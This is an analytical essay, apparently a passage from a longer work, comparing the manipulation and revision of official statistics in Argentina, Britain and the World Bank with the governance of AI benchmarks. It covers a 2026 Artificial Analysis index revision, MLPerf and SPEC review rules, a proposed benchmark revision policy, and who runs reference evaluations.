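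The shadow estimates varied in quality. Some of the consultancies that received Moreno's letters had no price index and inferred inflation from other economic data. People still relied on the estimates when money was at stake. Bevacqua said the labour ministry used her figures, and in February 2011 the education ministry agreed to raise teachers' pay by 30 per cent, three times the official inflation rate.

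### Rebuilding the index

The IMF censured Argentina in February 2013 over the quality of its data on inflation and economic output. INDEC introduced a new national index the next year, but many economists came to distrust that one too. After a change of government in December 2015, INDEC withdrew its index. It referred users to figures from the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis while it worked on a replacement.

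Bevacqua returned as technical director and estimated that a credible index would take about eight months. By her account, the new management then demanded one in two months and removed her in February 2016 when she refused. This pressure differed from that of 2007 because the new leaders wanted an honest index, but sooner than she thought was sound. INDEC published its new index in June, and the IMF lifted the censure in November.

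INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, attaches a warning to its figures from January 2007 to December 2015. A new price index can't correct the figures for those years, because nobody can go back and collect the prices. But a benchmark administrator who suspects that somebody has altered results can grade the models' original answers again if they were kept.

### Argentina, 2026

INDEC's next major dispute was over when to update the spending weights in its price index, which still came from a 2004 survey. INDEC had prepared new weights from a 2017–2018 survey and planned to introduce them with the January 2026 figures, due on 10 February. Marco Lavagna, the institute's head, resigned on 2 February. Within hours, the economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the change until disinflation was "consolidated", according to MercoPress' *Argentina's stats chief quits as Milei's government freezes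 inflation index overhaul* (2026). Caputo acknowledged that Lavagna had left because of the disagreement over timing.

The old weights reflect how people used to spend their money. According to C5N's *Cómo es el nuevo índice del Indec para medir la inflación*, food and non-alcoholic drinks would fall from 27.0 to 22.7 per cent of the index, while transport would rise from 11 to 14.3 and communications from 2.8 to 5.2. Services would gain about 12 percentage points in total. If services rise by 3 per cent in a month and goods by 1.5, moving 12 points of weight from goods to services adds 0.12 × 1.5, or 0.18 points, to that month's inflation. Under President Javier Milei, the prices of electricity, gas and transport, which the state used to subsidise heavily, have often risen faster than those of goods.

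Outsiders can estimate what the postponed index would have shown because INDEC still publishes price changes by category. Novedades del Sur's *El Gobierno frenó la nueva fórmula del IPC* gives an estimate for 2025 by Martín Rozada of Di Tella University. Infobae's *A cuánto habría llegado la inflación de octubre con el nuevo índice* (2026) gives newer estimates from the consultancy Equilibra. El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* gives an estimate from the consultancy Qualy that starts in December 2023, when Milei took office. The last column shows how much higher the price level would be with the new weights.

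| Period | Official inflation | On the new weights | Gap in the price level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (Rozada) | 31.5% | 33.6% | 1.6% |
| October 2026 | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| January to October 2026 (Equilibra) | 26.3% | 28.1% | 1.4% |
| Since December 2023 (Qualy) | 328.8% | 344.3% | 3.6% |

The gap for 2007 alone was 13 to 16 per cent. The American Statistical Association treated the two episodes as one pattern, writing in its *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) that the government was "once again interfering". The postponement did interfere with INDEC's plans, but these estimates don't suggest that anyone falsified a price. INDEC kept publishing the index with the old weights, and outsiders could recalculate it.

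### How an unchanged method can help a government

A government can keep an old method without falsifying anything or defending a new formula, and it can present the decision as caution. Milei's government had made falling inflation its main achievement, and the old weights made inflation look slightly lower. Opposition politicians accused it of protecting the president. "It's a trick," congresswoman Julia Strada said in Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026).

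Caputo's reason for postponing the new index was that inflation would fall anyway, and critics would then credit the index instead of the government's policy. El Ocho's *Luis Caputo confirmó que postergará la aplicación de la nueva medición* quotes him as saying that in May 2025, when monthly inflation was 1.5 per cent, January still seemed a good time for the switch. Inflation then rose again, which he blamed on political attacks and a collapse in the demand for money. He also pointed out that Lavagna's successor, Pedro Lines, had left INDEC during the manipulation under Moreno.

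His argument has some merit, because changing the method mid-trend makes the trend harder to read. But that is a reason to publish both versions for a while, as in an overlap run for a benchmark, so that nobody could attribute a fall in the old index to the new weights. The economists Hernán Lacunza and Fausto Spotorno suggested this, and the government declined.

Officials also gave conflicting accounts of what the new index would have shown. Caputo said that it made "virtually no difference". An official source quoted in Infobae's *La explicación del Gobierno por la postergación de la medición del IPC* (2026) claimed that the new figure would have been 0.1 points lower. MDZ's *El FMI cruzó los datos de inflación del INDEC* reported that official sources thought the new figures would have been higher than the president wanted. These statements may all have some basis, since the new index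 could be lower in one month and higher over a year. If the difference really was negligible, though, the government had little reason to fear the switch.

The timetable also moved. In February, officials expected to introduce the new index from August, by which time they hoped monthly inflation would be below 1 per cent. The IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026), published in May, called the method outdated and suggested more independence for INDEC and "early publication" of inflation data with updated weights. The government repeated that it would wait until disinflation was firmly established. This condition is circular because the government measures disinflation with the index it is putting off replacing.

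By the end of September, the coming election had become another reason to wait. The president's spokesman, Adrián Ravier, said some methods needed updating but that changing them now could provoke criticism (El Cordillerano, *Tras las críticas de Milei al INDEC, el Gobierno descartó cambios*, 2026). In mid-November INDEC was still using the old weights, and monthly inflation was 2.2 per cent.

Milei has meanwhile begun to dispute INDEC's figures on economic activity. Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026) reports that seasonally adjusted activity fell by 2.9 per cent in July. Milei said the official measures "measure badly" and preferred the trend-cycle, a smoothed series that INDEC also publishes. His government had accepted an outdated method for prices but objected to the standard one for activity, and both choices favoured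 it. He may still be right that rapid economic change distorts the seasonal adjustment.

Keeping the old price index won't always help the government. iProfesional's *El último dato de IPC erosiona las bases del plan económico* points out that Argentines ate 63.9 kilograms of beef a head in 2004 and now eat about 46, so the index gives beef too much weight. Beef usually gets more expensive before Christmas, and the old index would then overstate inflation. Similarly, a benchmark that a developer keeps because its current model does well on it can hurt that developer later.

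### Britain's unemployment count

In Britain in the 1980s, the way of counting the unemployed kept changing. The monthly figure came from the offices that paid benefits and helped people find work, so a change in benefit rules could alter the count even if nobody had found or lost a job. Margaret Thatcher's government, in office from 1979, faced rising unemployment and stood to benefit from a lower figure.

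The table shows some of the main changes. The October 1979 figure comes from Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HL Deb 05 March 1986 vol 472 cc293-4WA*, 1986), and the July 1981 figure comes from Radical Statistics, a group of critical statisticians. The others are rounded official estimates.

| Date | Change | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Claimants attend the benefit office every two weeks | +20,000 |
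| July 1981 | Men of 60 and over on long-term benefit can get a higher rate if they stop registering for work | −30,000 by May 1982 |
| October 1982 | The count covers people claiming benefits instead of people registered for work | −190,000 |
| 1983 | Many men of 60 and over no longer have to sign on | −160,000 |
| March 1986 | Officials compile the count two weeks later | −50,000 |

Together these changes lowered the count by about 410,000, when the official total was a little over three million. The sum is only a rough guide, because the effect of each change varied over time.

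In July 1986 the government also began to publish an unemployment rate with a larger denominator, the whole working population. Suppose three million people are unemployed and 21 million are employees. The rate is 3/24, or 12.5 per cent. Adding three million self-employed people and members of the armed forces to the denominator lowers the rate to 3/27, or 11.1 per cent.

The number of changes depends on what qualifies as a change. The ministerial answer of March 1986 listed five with a discernible effect on adult unemployment. In Hansard's *HL Deb 15 May 1987 vol 487 cc825-6WA* (1987), Lord Young, the employment secretary, accepted only the switch of October 1982 as a possible change of definition. An answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 28 October 1988 vol 139 cc447-8W* (1988) gave two changes to the method of calculation. By 1996 ministers counted nine that had affected coverage, according to Hansard's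 *HC Deb 20 February 1996 vol 272 c105W* (1996). The Unemployment Unit, an independent research and campaign group, counted about thirty, nearly all of which reduced the unemployment figure.

These counts of the changes need not contradict each other. The critics included changes in benefit rules that moved people out of the unemployment count, while ministers left out many of these changes because the statistical definition had stayed the same. The effects of some changes were also uncertain. Radical Statistics listed the taxation of unemployment benefit from July 1982 but gave no estimate for it. In Hansard's *HL Deb 06 October 1986 vol 480 cc114-7WA* (1986), the government wrote that people had expected an effect but "none was evident". The October 1979 change raised the unemployment count, so the claim that every change lowered it is wrong.

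The official reasons for the changes were often reasonable. Registration at jobcentres became voluntary in October 1982, so a count of registered people would have become incomplete. The later compilation date in 1986 gave officials time to remove people who had already found work. The move to fortnightly attendance in 1979 had probably left more of these people in the count, so the 1986 change may have partly reversed its effect. But the government itself had chosen to make registration voluntary. That gave the statisticians little choice but to change the count, and the new one left out jobless people who weren't entitled to benefits.

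Two series were meant to make unemployment figures comparable across changes in the official count. The Department of Employment's *Unemployment statistics* recalculated the seasonally adjusted figures for earlier years as if the current coverage had always applied. The Unemployment Unit instead estimated current unemployment using the definition from before the October 1982 switch, which gave totals several hundred thousand above the official ones. A benchmark administrator has the same choice and can run old models on the new version or new models on the old one.

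Both series could show whether unemployment was rising or falling, but they differed on its level, which was what people argued about. The official series alone showed a consistent trend but gave no sign that every year's figure left out many people who would once have counted as unemployed. The Unit had to estimate the number of people whom no office was counting any more, and those estimates probably became less reliable over time.

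Confidence returned largely because of the Labour Force Survey, which the government made its main measure of unemployment in 1998. The survey asks a sample of people whether they are without work, have looked for a job and could start one, whatever benefits they receive. A minister can't lower the survey's unemployment figure by changing who is entitled to a benefit, unless people also change their answers about looking for work.

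### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments advertised their positions, and some reformed their laws to rank higher. The ranked countries were also the bank's shareholders and borrowers.

In 2017 the World Bank wanted its members to contribute more capital, and Chinese officials were unhappy with their country's rank in the bank's Doing Business report. WilmerHale, the law firm the bank's board hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that a draft had placed China 85th, down from 78th the year before, and that aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had looked for ways to improve the result. The firm found that staff tried changes of method, such as including Hong Kong's data, and finally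 altered China's answers on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. The published report placed China 78th again.

These changes added about one point on a 100-point scale, but that made a difference of seven places because so many countries had similar scores. The search for a suitable method resembles a developer's search through test settings for the best score. WilmerHale also found irregularities in the edition published in 2019. According to its report, Simeon Djankov, one of the founders of *Doing Business*, had staff change Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would replace Jordan as the most improved.

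After employees reported concerns internally, the bank suspended publication in August 2020. In its own review that December, it restored China to 85th place in the 2018 edition and moved Azerbaijan up from 34th to 28th in the 2020 edition. The irregularities had therefore not always favoured the country concerned.

Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, rejected WilmerHale's findings about her role. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the report in 2017, said Georgieva had never pressured him to change the data. In October 2021 the IMF's board reviewed the case, found that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and kept her in office. The board's decision concerned her conduct and left the correction to China's rank in place.

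The earlier dispute about Chile concerned the ranking's method. Chile had fallen from 34th to 57th within a few years under the left-wing president Michelle Bachelet. In January 2018 the bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the Wall Street Journal that business conditions there had not worsened by the measures the bank used before. He apologised to Chile and suggested that politics might have influenced the changes in method. Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had run the ranking, called the accusation baseless. Romer soon withdrew the suggestion of bias and left the bank, and an outside review that the bank commissioned found no evidence of manipulation.

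Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a research institute, recalculated the World Bank's Doing Business ranking with a constant method. Chile's position barely moved, so the new indicators accounted for most of the fall in its published rank. The recalculation couldn't show why the staff had chosen those indicators, because even a neutral revision can hurt one country badly. The bank had published the new ranks without making clear how the change of method affected Chile's.

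The bank closed *Doing Business* in September 2021. Its successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. The bank publishes the data and code needed to reproduce the scores. It has also dropped the overall ranking, so governments no longer have one to lobby over, though they can still care about their scores on each topic.

### What carries over to AI benchmarks

In these cases, the people who wanted a particular result had power over those who produced the figures. Argentina's government appoints the head of INDEC. The British ministry that published the unemployment count was part of the government that wrote the benefit rules, and the World Bank needed China as a shareholder. An AI developer can have similar power over a benchmark if it pays for the test or decides whether the administrator gets access to its models.

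A change can be well justified and still be made under pressure. Britain had a sound reason to stop counting registrations, and Argentina's government had a plausible one for delaying its new weights. A pattern of decisions is better evidence of pressure than a single decision, as it is with a developer's corrections to its own scores. Outsiders have reason to worry if an administrator quickly makes well-founded changes that help a developer but postpones equally well-founded ones that don't.

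The comparison with official statistics is weaker in other respects. Statistical agencies have a legal duty to publish, and laws and codes give their staff some protection. These protections didn't keep Bevacqua in her job, but prosecutors could investigate whether anyone had broken the law on confidential survey data, and the IMF could censure Argentina as a member. A benchmark company that dismisses an inconvenient analyst or delays a correction may not break any rule specific to its work, and no outside body has a duty to respond.

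Benchmark makers also have rivals, so a developer that dislikes one benchmark can report another in its next launch post, and the old one may lose its users without any public dispute. Argentina's bondholders did not have that choice, because their contracts named the official index. A benchmark's administrator can therefore feel pressure to keep a lenient scoring rule even if nobody has asked it to. Competition also helps, because a rival evaluator can publish its own results without waiting for the first one to reform.

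Outsiders can keep a shadow series only if they can observe the underlying data. Cavallo could read Argentine supermarket prices on the internet, and the government had no practical way to hide them. Outsiders can save the tasks from a public benchmark and keep testing new models on them as long as developers offer access to the models. If the benchmark is private, they can continue the old series only if the administrator gave someone else a copy of the tasks before the dispute began.

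## Setting rules for who may revise a test and when

No statistics law protects a benchmark company's staff, but the company can adopt the rules that statistical offices and financial benchmark administrators follow. These rules make it harder to choose a revision because of its result, though they don't guarantee that the revision is correct.

### The codes for statistics and finance

The UN Statistical Commission adopted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under the second principle, statistical agencies should choose their own methods, based on "strictly professional considerations". Under the third, they should publish information about their sources and methods. None of the ten principles gives a procedure for changing a method.

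The 2017 edition of the European Statistics Code of Practice gives the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for the methods and for the content and timing of releases. The office must give advance notice of major changes in method, correct errors as soon as possible, and publicise them. The law must state the grounds for dismissing the head, and these can't include grounds that compromise professional independence.

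The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, published its Principles for Financial Benchmarks in July 2013, after banks had manipulated Libor, an interest rate calculated from their own submissions. Under the principles, a benchmark's administrator defines in advance what counts as a material change, publishes its reasons for proposing one, and gives users enough time to analyse the effect and comment. It then publishes a summary of the comments and its reply. An oversight body scrutinises the change.

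The statistical codes are mainly meant to protect experts from their government, while IOSCO's principles also cover administrators and contributors who have their own interests. The administrator of an AI benchmark may need both kinds of rule, because developers can pressure it and it may have commercial reasons to prefer one result. Together, the codes and principles suggest six safeguards.

| Safeguard | Basis | In a benchmark |
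|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds for change | UN principles, IOSCO | A published list of acceptable reasons |
| Notice before results are known | European code and IOSCO, made stricter | The change is public before the newest models take the new version |
| Consultation | IOSCO | Developers and users comment, and the administrator replies in public |
| Decision by people without a stake | All three | Developers can comment but not vote |
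| Old and new results published together | Statistical practice, as in the American reading tests | An overlap run, with both scores in one table |
| Dated explanation | European code, IOSCO | A changelog entry with the day, the reason and the effect |

The second safeguard goes further than the codes because a benchmark administrator can run today's models on a proposed version, look at the ranking and then decide whether to go ahead. A price statistics office that announces a new formula for next year can't preview the result this way, because it doesn't know next year's prices.

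Suppose an administrator has six sound changes to a test ready, and each moves the gap between models A and B by one point, three in A's favour and three in B's. Introducing all six leaves the gap unchanged, but if the administrator sees a result that seems unfair to B and introduces only the three that help B, the gap moves three points in B's favour. A reviewer who examined those three changes one at a time would approve them all, because each is sound.

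### What protection cost the Retail Prices Index

Rules that make a method hard to change also make its mistakes hard to correct. The UK's Retail Prices Index (RPI), for example, still uses a formula that the country's statisticians rejected in 2013.

The RPI uses the Carli formula, which takes the ordinary average of price ratios, for part of its basket. Suppose one shirt goes from £10 to £20 and back to £10, while another stays at £10. In the first step the ratios are 2 and 1, with an average of 1.5. In the second they are 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Linking the steps gives 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, so the index rises 12.5 per cent even though both prices end where they started. The geometric mean gives √2 × √0.5 = 1, which correctly shows no change. The UK's other main index, the consumer prices index (CPI), uses the geometric mean for most of its basket. The RPI links its steps once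 a year instead of at every price change, which limits the error but doesn't remove it.

In 2010 the Office for National Statistics changed how it collected clothing prices, which swing widely between full price and sales. This widened the gap that the formulas caused between the two indices from about half a percentage point a year to between 0.8 and 0.9. The office consulted users in autumn 2012. In January 2013 the National Statistician, Jil Matheson, concluded that the Carli formula did not meet international standards, but she kept it in the RPI. She gave weight to users who needed a long series without major changes, above all for index-linked government bonds. Investors had expected a lower index, so the price of these bonds jumped.

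The office started a corrected series, the RPIJ, alongside the RPI, and the UK Statistics Authority took away the RPI's status as a National Statistic. Contracts that named the RPI still used it. The office stopped publishing the RPIJ in 2017.

The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 also protected the old formula. Section 21 requires the Authority to publish the RPI every month and to consult the Bank of England before changing the index's coverage or basic calculation. If the Bank judges that the change is fundamental and would materially harm the holders of certain index-linked gilts, the Authority needs the consent of the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister. Routine updates, such as new spending weights each year, don't need the Chancellor's consent.

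Bondholders mattered because the RPI determines how much the government owes them. A government that could lower the index could cut its own debt, as Argentina's did. The terms of the older gilts therefore let holders demand early repayment after a fundamental change that harmed them. Gilts first issued since 2002 don't have this clause, and the last of the older ones matures in July 2030. It is odd for the Chancellor to hold the veto, because the Chancellor represents the debtor and gains from a lower index. The holders were instead protected by the Bank's independent judgement and their right to early repayment.

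Rail passengers and graduates paid more because the error stayed in the RPI, and they had no clause like the bondholders'. In January 2019 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee criticised the Authority for leaving a known error in place, and the government for "index shopping". The government used the lower CPI to raise most benefits, but the RPI for rail fares and the interest on student loans. If the formula adds 0.8 points a year, a payment that follows the RPI from 2013 to 2030 ends up about 14.5 per cent higher than it would with a sound formula.

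In March 2019 the Authority asked the Chancellor to agree to end the RPI eventually and, until then, to calculate it with the methods of the CPIH, a version of the consumer prices index that includes homeowners' housing costs. Sajid Javid, then Chancellor, refused consent for any date before 2025 and promised a consultation on the years after that. In November 2020 his successor, Rishi Sunak, refused consent for any date before 2030. The Authority will therefore make the change in February 2030, when it no longer needs consent. The government has offered no compensation to holders of later gilts. The trustees of the BT, Ford and Marks & Spencer pension schemes challenged the decision, but the High Court dismissed their case in September 2022.

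Seventeen years will have passed between the diagnosis and the correction. Some of that delay was fair to people who had bought bonds on certain terms, but the law protected the index when it could have protected only those contracts. A benchmark administrator can avoid a similar delay by running the corrected version alongside the old one until a fixed date.

### Three versions in five days

The Artificial Analysis case in September 2026 had the opposite problem, because the company could change its method overnight. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of about ten benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the model scored 61 on the index. According to Artificial Analysis's launch-day text, quoted by Willison, Astra was level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The next day Artificial Analysis replaced version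 4.1.1 of the index with version 4.2, and it released version 4.3 three days later.

In the table of four models' scores, 57 and 55 come from a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Sol's 51 follows from the company's remark that Astra was four points ahead.

| Model | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 55 | 53 | −8 |
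| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | – | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 51 | 47 | −14 |

All four models scored lower because the new tests were harder, but Astra dropped 8 points and the others dropped 12 to 14. Changing the test therefore raised Astra by four to six points relative to the other three. OpenAI's new model went from no improvement on its predecessor to a six-point lead, and from five points behind its main rival to a tie.

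When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of its index, it said it had removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because the test no longer separated the best models. It also added two tests of office work and document reading, and doubled the weight of tests with private tasks or answers to 40 per cent to make the index harder for developers to game. The company had been preparing these changes for months as part of version 5 and had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through recent launches, but it now wanted to release some of them early because models were improving so quickly. In the announcement of version 4.3, it wrote that each change "stands on its own merits".

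The company acknowledged that the new results had influenced the timing. It denied that OpenAI or investors had influenced the decision.

Critics mostly accepted that the old index was poor. It scored Astra level with Sol, which looked wrong to the many users who found Astra clearly better. But the critics objected that Artificial Analysis had changed the index only after an embarrassing result, and suspected it of wanting the scores to match people's expectations. One proposed remedy was to update the index on fixed dates, regardless of the latest scores.

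A surprising result can be good evidence that a test is faulty, as it was in 1986, when American reading scores suddenly fell. But the people who ran that assessment then tested pupils on both forms. Artificial Analysis could have made a similar comparison with almost no extra work, because it had already run Astra and Fable 5.1 on both the old and new versions.

The parts of the index that it did publish don't suggest that it chose tests to suit OpenAI. In version 4.2, Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 33.2 to 26.2 per cent on the new document test, GDP.pdf, which has a weight of 10 per cent, so that lead is worth 0.7 points on the index. But Anthropic's models led on the other new test, AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 15 per cent. In version 4.3, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 7.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is worth another 0.7 points on the index. That version replaced only 15 per cent of the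 index, so to close a two-point gap, the difference between the models on that part had to shift by about 13 points in Astra's favour. Because the published index scores are rounded to whole numbers, the true shift could be much smaller or nearly twice as large.

Judged by the six safeguards, the two updates did well on explanation and badly on timing.

| Safeguard | Versions 4.2 and 4.3 |
|---|---|
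| Stated grounds | Met. The reasons are specific and plausible |
| Notice before results were known | Not met. Version 4.2 was in force when the company announced it, a day after Astra's first score |
| Consultation | Not met. The announcements mention none |
| Decision by people without a stake | Not shown. The company decided and named no outside reviewer |
| Old and new results together | Not met. The text of the announcements gives only new index scores |
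| Dated explanation | Mostly met. Each version has a list of changes, but the version history gives only months |

When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1 on 6 August, with new judge models for three of the tests, it reported that most models' scores moved by less than a point and that the largest gain was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The version number marked this as a minor update, but 2.7 points is more than the gap between many models ranked next to each other. Artificial Analysis published no such figures for the much larger changes in September.

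The record for September also has smaller gaps. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 9 September, gives Astra's score as 53 without mentioning that it had been 61 six days before. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a change in how models received the page images of GDP.pdf, but the short changelog in the announcement of version 4.3 omits it. Astra's score on that test fell from 33.2 per cent on 4 September to 31 per cent on 9 September. The new image handling may be the reason, or the company may have rerun the model.

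None of this contradicts the company's denial. But a fixed date for updates would have made the denial unnecessary, because nobody could have suspected that Astra's score determined the timing. Artificial Analysis could have kept version 4.1.1 as the official index until the end of the month, warned that it might underrate Astra, and published version 4.2 beside it as a preview.

### What became of version 5

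Two more revisions followed in September, one with new judge models and one with a new way of calculating ratings from head-to-head comparisons. Version 5 came out on 28 October, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Private tests or hidden answers now account for 60 per cent of the weight. In November, version 5.0.1 improved the grading of a physics test, and the company regraded all models on it.

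Artificial Analysis gave users better notice this time, writing in early September that version 5 was coming and that the private share would rise again. But users could not have examined all of version 5 beforehand, because FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test with a weight of 15 per cent, came out on the same day. The weight of GDP.pdf, which had joined the index in September, fell from 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

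Artificial Analysis also compared some results across versions. The gap between the leading model and the strongest open-weights model was 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5, though the open model's developer had not yet released the weights. Readers can see from such a comparison that the new test, rather than any change in the models, widened the gap.

None of the nine tests in version 4.1.1, which was still in use at the start of September, remains unchanged in version 5. The company dropped or replaced six, and the other three continue as a new edition or a harder subset. A score of 60 from August is therefore hardly comparable to a score of 60 from November, even though both are reported under the same index name.

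Artificial Analysis dealt with this by adding a second index. The Progress Index, launched with version 5, places models released since November 2022 on one scale using item response theory, much as Epoch AI's index does. The charts of capability over time in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now use the Progress Index, while the Intelligence Index ranks current models. This division is sensible, but values on such a scale can shift, so the Progress Index doesn't replace a frozen test.

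Outsiders can preserve some of the record. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka stores the date of every copy he takes, and his software checks the model's exact name and the index version before updating a score. If the check fails, the software writes nothing, so old results can't end up unnoticed in a new table.

### When the measured firms vote

Firms that compete on a benchmark can also write its rules together, so that no single firm controls a revision. Chip and computer makers sit on the committees that decide the rules at both MLCommons and the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). MLCommons runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train or run AI models. SPEC has measured processors and other hardware since 1988.

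| | MLPerf | SPEC CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a version | Each round has a number, and the rules and reference code are settled before results are due | One suite, such as CPU 2017, stays in use for years |
| Review | Competing submitters examine each other's code and logs before publication | A committee of members reviews results before SPEC publishes them |
| Labels | Benchmark, version, division and entry number; results that skipped the review must be marked as unverified | The exact metric; results that don't meet the rules must be marked as estimates |
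| Withdrawal | Submitters can withdraw before publication; results found to break the rules later lose their valid status | A non-compliant result stays listed, with the reason in place of the score |

MLPerf uses divisions to separate two kinds of results that AI developers often mix in one table. In the closed division, everyone runs an equivalent of the same reference model, so the results compare the systems. In the open division, submitters can change the model to show what else is possible. Each entry must also state whether the system is available to customers, will be available soon, or is an internal prototype. A similar rule would have required Meta to label its special version of Llama 4 Maverick.

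If SPEC has to change the programs or rules partway through a version's life to keep the comparison fair, it can rename the metric, for example by adding a letter to the year. This is useful because people who copy the score into another table also copy the new name, and with it the warning that the test has changed.

Review by competitors works because each firm has a reason to look for its rivals' tricks and the expertise to find them. SPEC has also acted against Intel, a powerful member. In early 2024 it marked more than 2,600 published CPU 2017 results as non-compliant because an Intel compiler contained an optimisation that relied on knowledge of one benchmark program and would help little other software. The results had already passed review, and some were more than a year old. SPEC removed the scores but left the entries on its site with an explanation, so anyone who had used a score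 could find out why it was removed.

Letting the measured firms vote on a test's rules protects each firm from the others, but it offers less protection against interests they share. All of them may prefer a test that makes the whole industry look fast, or want to avoid an expensive new one. Customers and small newcomers have fewer votes or none. MLPerf settles its rules before firms submit, but each firm can test its own system in private first and so know its own results when it votes. Submitters also see each other's results during the review and can withdraw before publication. If a firm drops out because it is behind, the published table overstates how well the typical entrant did.

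For AI models these problems would be worse. So few developers compete at the frontier that two or three could form a majority. They could share transcripts, settings and harness code, but they won't hand over their models' weights, so they can't review each other as thoroughly as hardware firms do. It seems better to copy the consortia's rules on review, labels and withdrawal, but leave the vote to people outside the firms being measured.

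### A model revision policy

This policy is for an administrator with a small staff, and its numbers are suggestions. The exception for urgent errors needs the most care, because almost any change can be called urgent after an awkward result. In the September updates, Artificial Analysis corrected an error that did affect scores. The grading software for one test, SciCode, had stopped programs after 60 seconds and counted slow but correct ones as failures, so Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds. An administrator could fix an error like this at once. The new tests and new weights in the same updates could have waited for the next scheduled date.

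1. The administrator changes the test only to correct an error, replace a part that no longer runs, respond to leaked answers, or restore the test's ability to separate strong models. A surprising ranking justifies an investigation but is not itself a ground for change.
2. Changes take effect on two dates a year, which the administrator announces a year ahead.
3. At least 60 days before each date, the administrator publishes the exact changes, the ground for each and the new version number. For private tasks it publishes a cryptographic commitment. It estimates the effect on a fixed set of older models, and runs no model from the past six months on the new version until the panel has decided.
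4. Anyone can comment for 30 days. The administrator publishes the comments with their authors' affiliations, and its replies.
5. A panel of five decides by majority. Its members have had no job, payment or shares from a measured developer, or from an investor in the administrator, in the past two years. They judge each proposal before they learn which models it helps. The administrator also publishes the proposals they reject or postpone.
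6. For a year after a change, every table shows old and new scores side by side for all models that took both versions. The old scores stay online after that.
7. The explanation carries the day of the change, the reason, the people who asked for it and the measured effect on each developer's models.
8. If a contract or a safety commitment names the old version, the administrator keeps running it for up to two years. The panel can extend this once, with published reasons.
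9. Between the scheduled dates, the administrator can act only on an error that makes published scores wrong or exposes private tasks. It first marks the affected scores as doubtful. With the agreement of two panel members, it can then repair that one fault, but it can't add tasks, change weights or alter the rules for what counts as success. It publishes the old and new scores and an explanation within a day.
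10. An urgent repair applies to every model, and the administrator also searches for errors of the same kind that had raised scores. The repair lapses after 30 days unless the full panel confirms it. The administrator keeps a public count of urgent repairs and of which developers gained from them, and a third repair within twelve months triggers an outside audit.

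## Deciding who runs the reference evaluation

A revision policy covers how the administrator changes a test, but somebody also has to run the test on each new model. Whoever runs it chooses every setting that the version doesn't specify, and often decides whether to release the result.

### Four arrangements

A developer can run the test itself from a published specification. An outside evaluator can test the model once the public can use it, or earlier with the developer's help. A law or a large buyer can also require an outside test before the model is sold.

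| | Who can still choose the version | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer runs a published specification** | The developer, wherever the specification leaves a setting open | None for the run, but outsiders need the full logs to check it | Small for the administrator, because the developer pays for the computing |
| **An outsider tests the released model** | The outsider, though the developer controls what its API offers | A customer account and, for private tasks, an agreement that the developer won't keep them | The outsider pays list prices or accepts donated credits |
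| **An outsider tests before release** | The outsider, within the developer's conditions; the developer picks the checkpoint | Early access, usually under a confidentiality agreement | The same, plus staff who can work to a launch schedule |
| **A law or buyer requires an outside test** | Whoever wrote the requirement or, if it names no test, the developer | A right to test, set out in the law or contract | Usually the developer pays and passes the cost on |

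Outside testing can be expensive. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that administers the ARC-AGI benchmarks, ran GPT-6 Astra twelve times on ARC-AGI-3. At list prices, each run cost between $17,332 and $49,791, and the total was about $358,500. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000 with no stated exception, so all twelve runs exceeded the limit. An evaluator with a small budget has to choose which models to test, and it may come to depend on free credits from the companies whose models it tests. ARC Prize accepts such credits and discloses them.

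An outside evaluator who waits for a model's release can choose the settings freely, but by then the developer's own numbers have already spread. Testing before release solves that problem but gives the developer more control. ARC Prize limits this control by publishing results from pre-release tests no later than 30 days after the model comes out, whatever a sponsor wants. This deadline doesn't apply if the model is never released. For example, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the policy would not require an evaluator who had tested it to publish anything.

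### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and goals by playing, and it scores higher if it needs fewer actions relative to human players. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the model, 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the "provider adapter".

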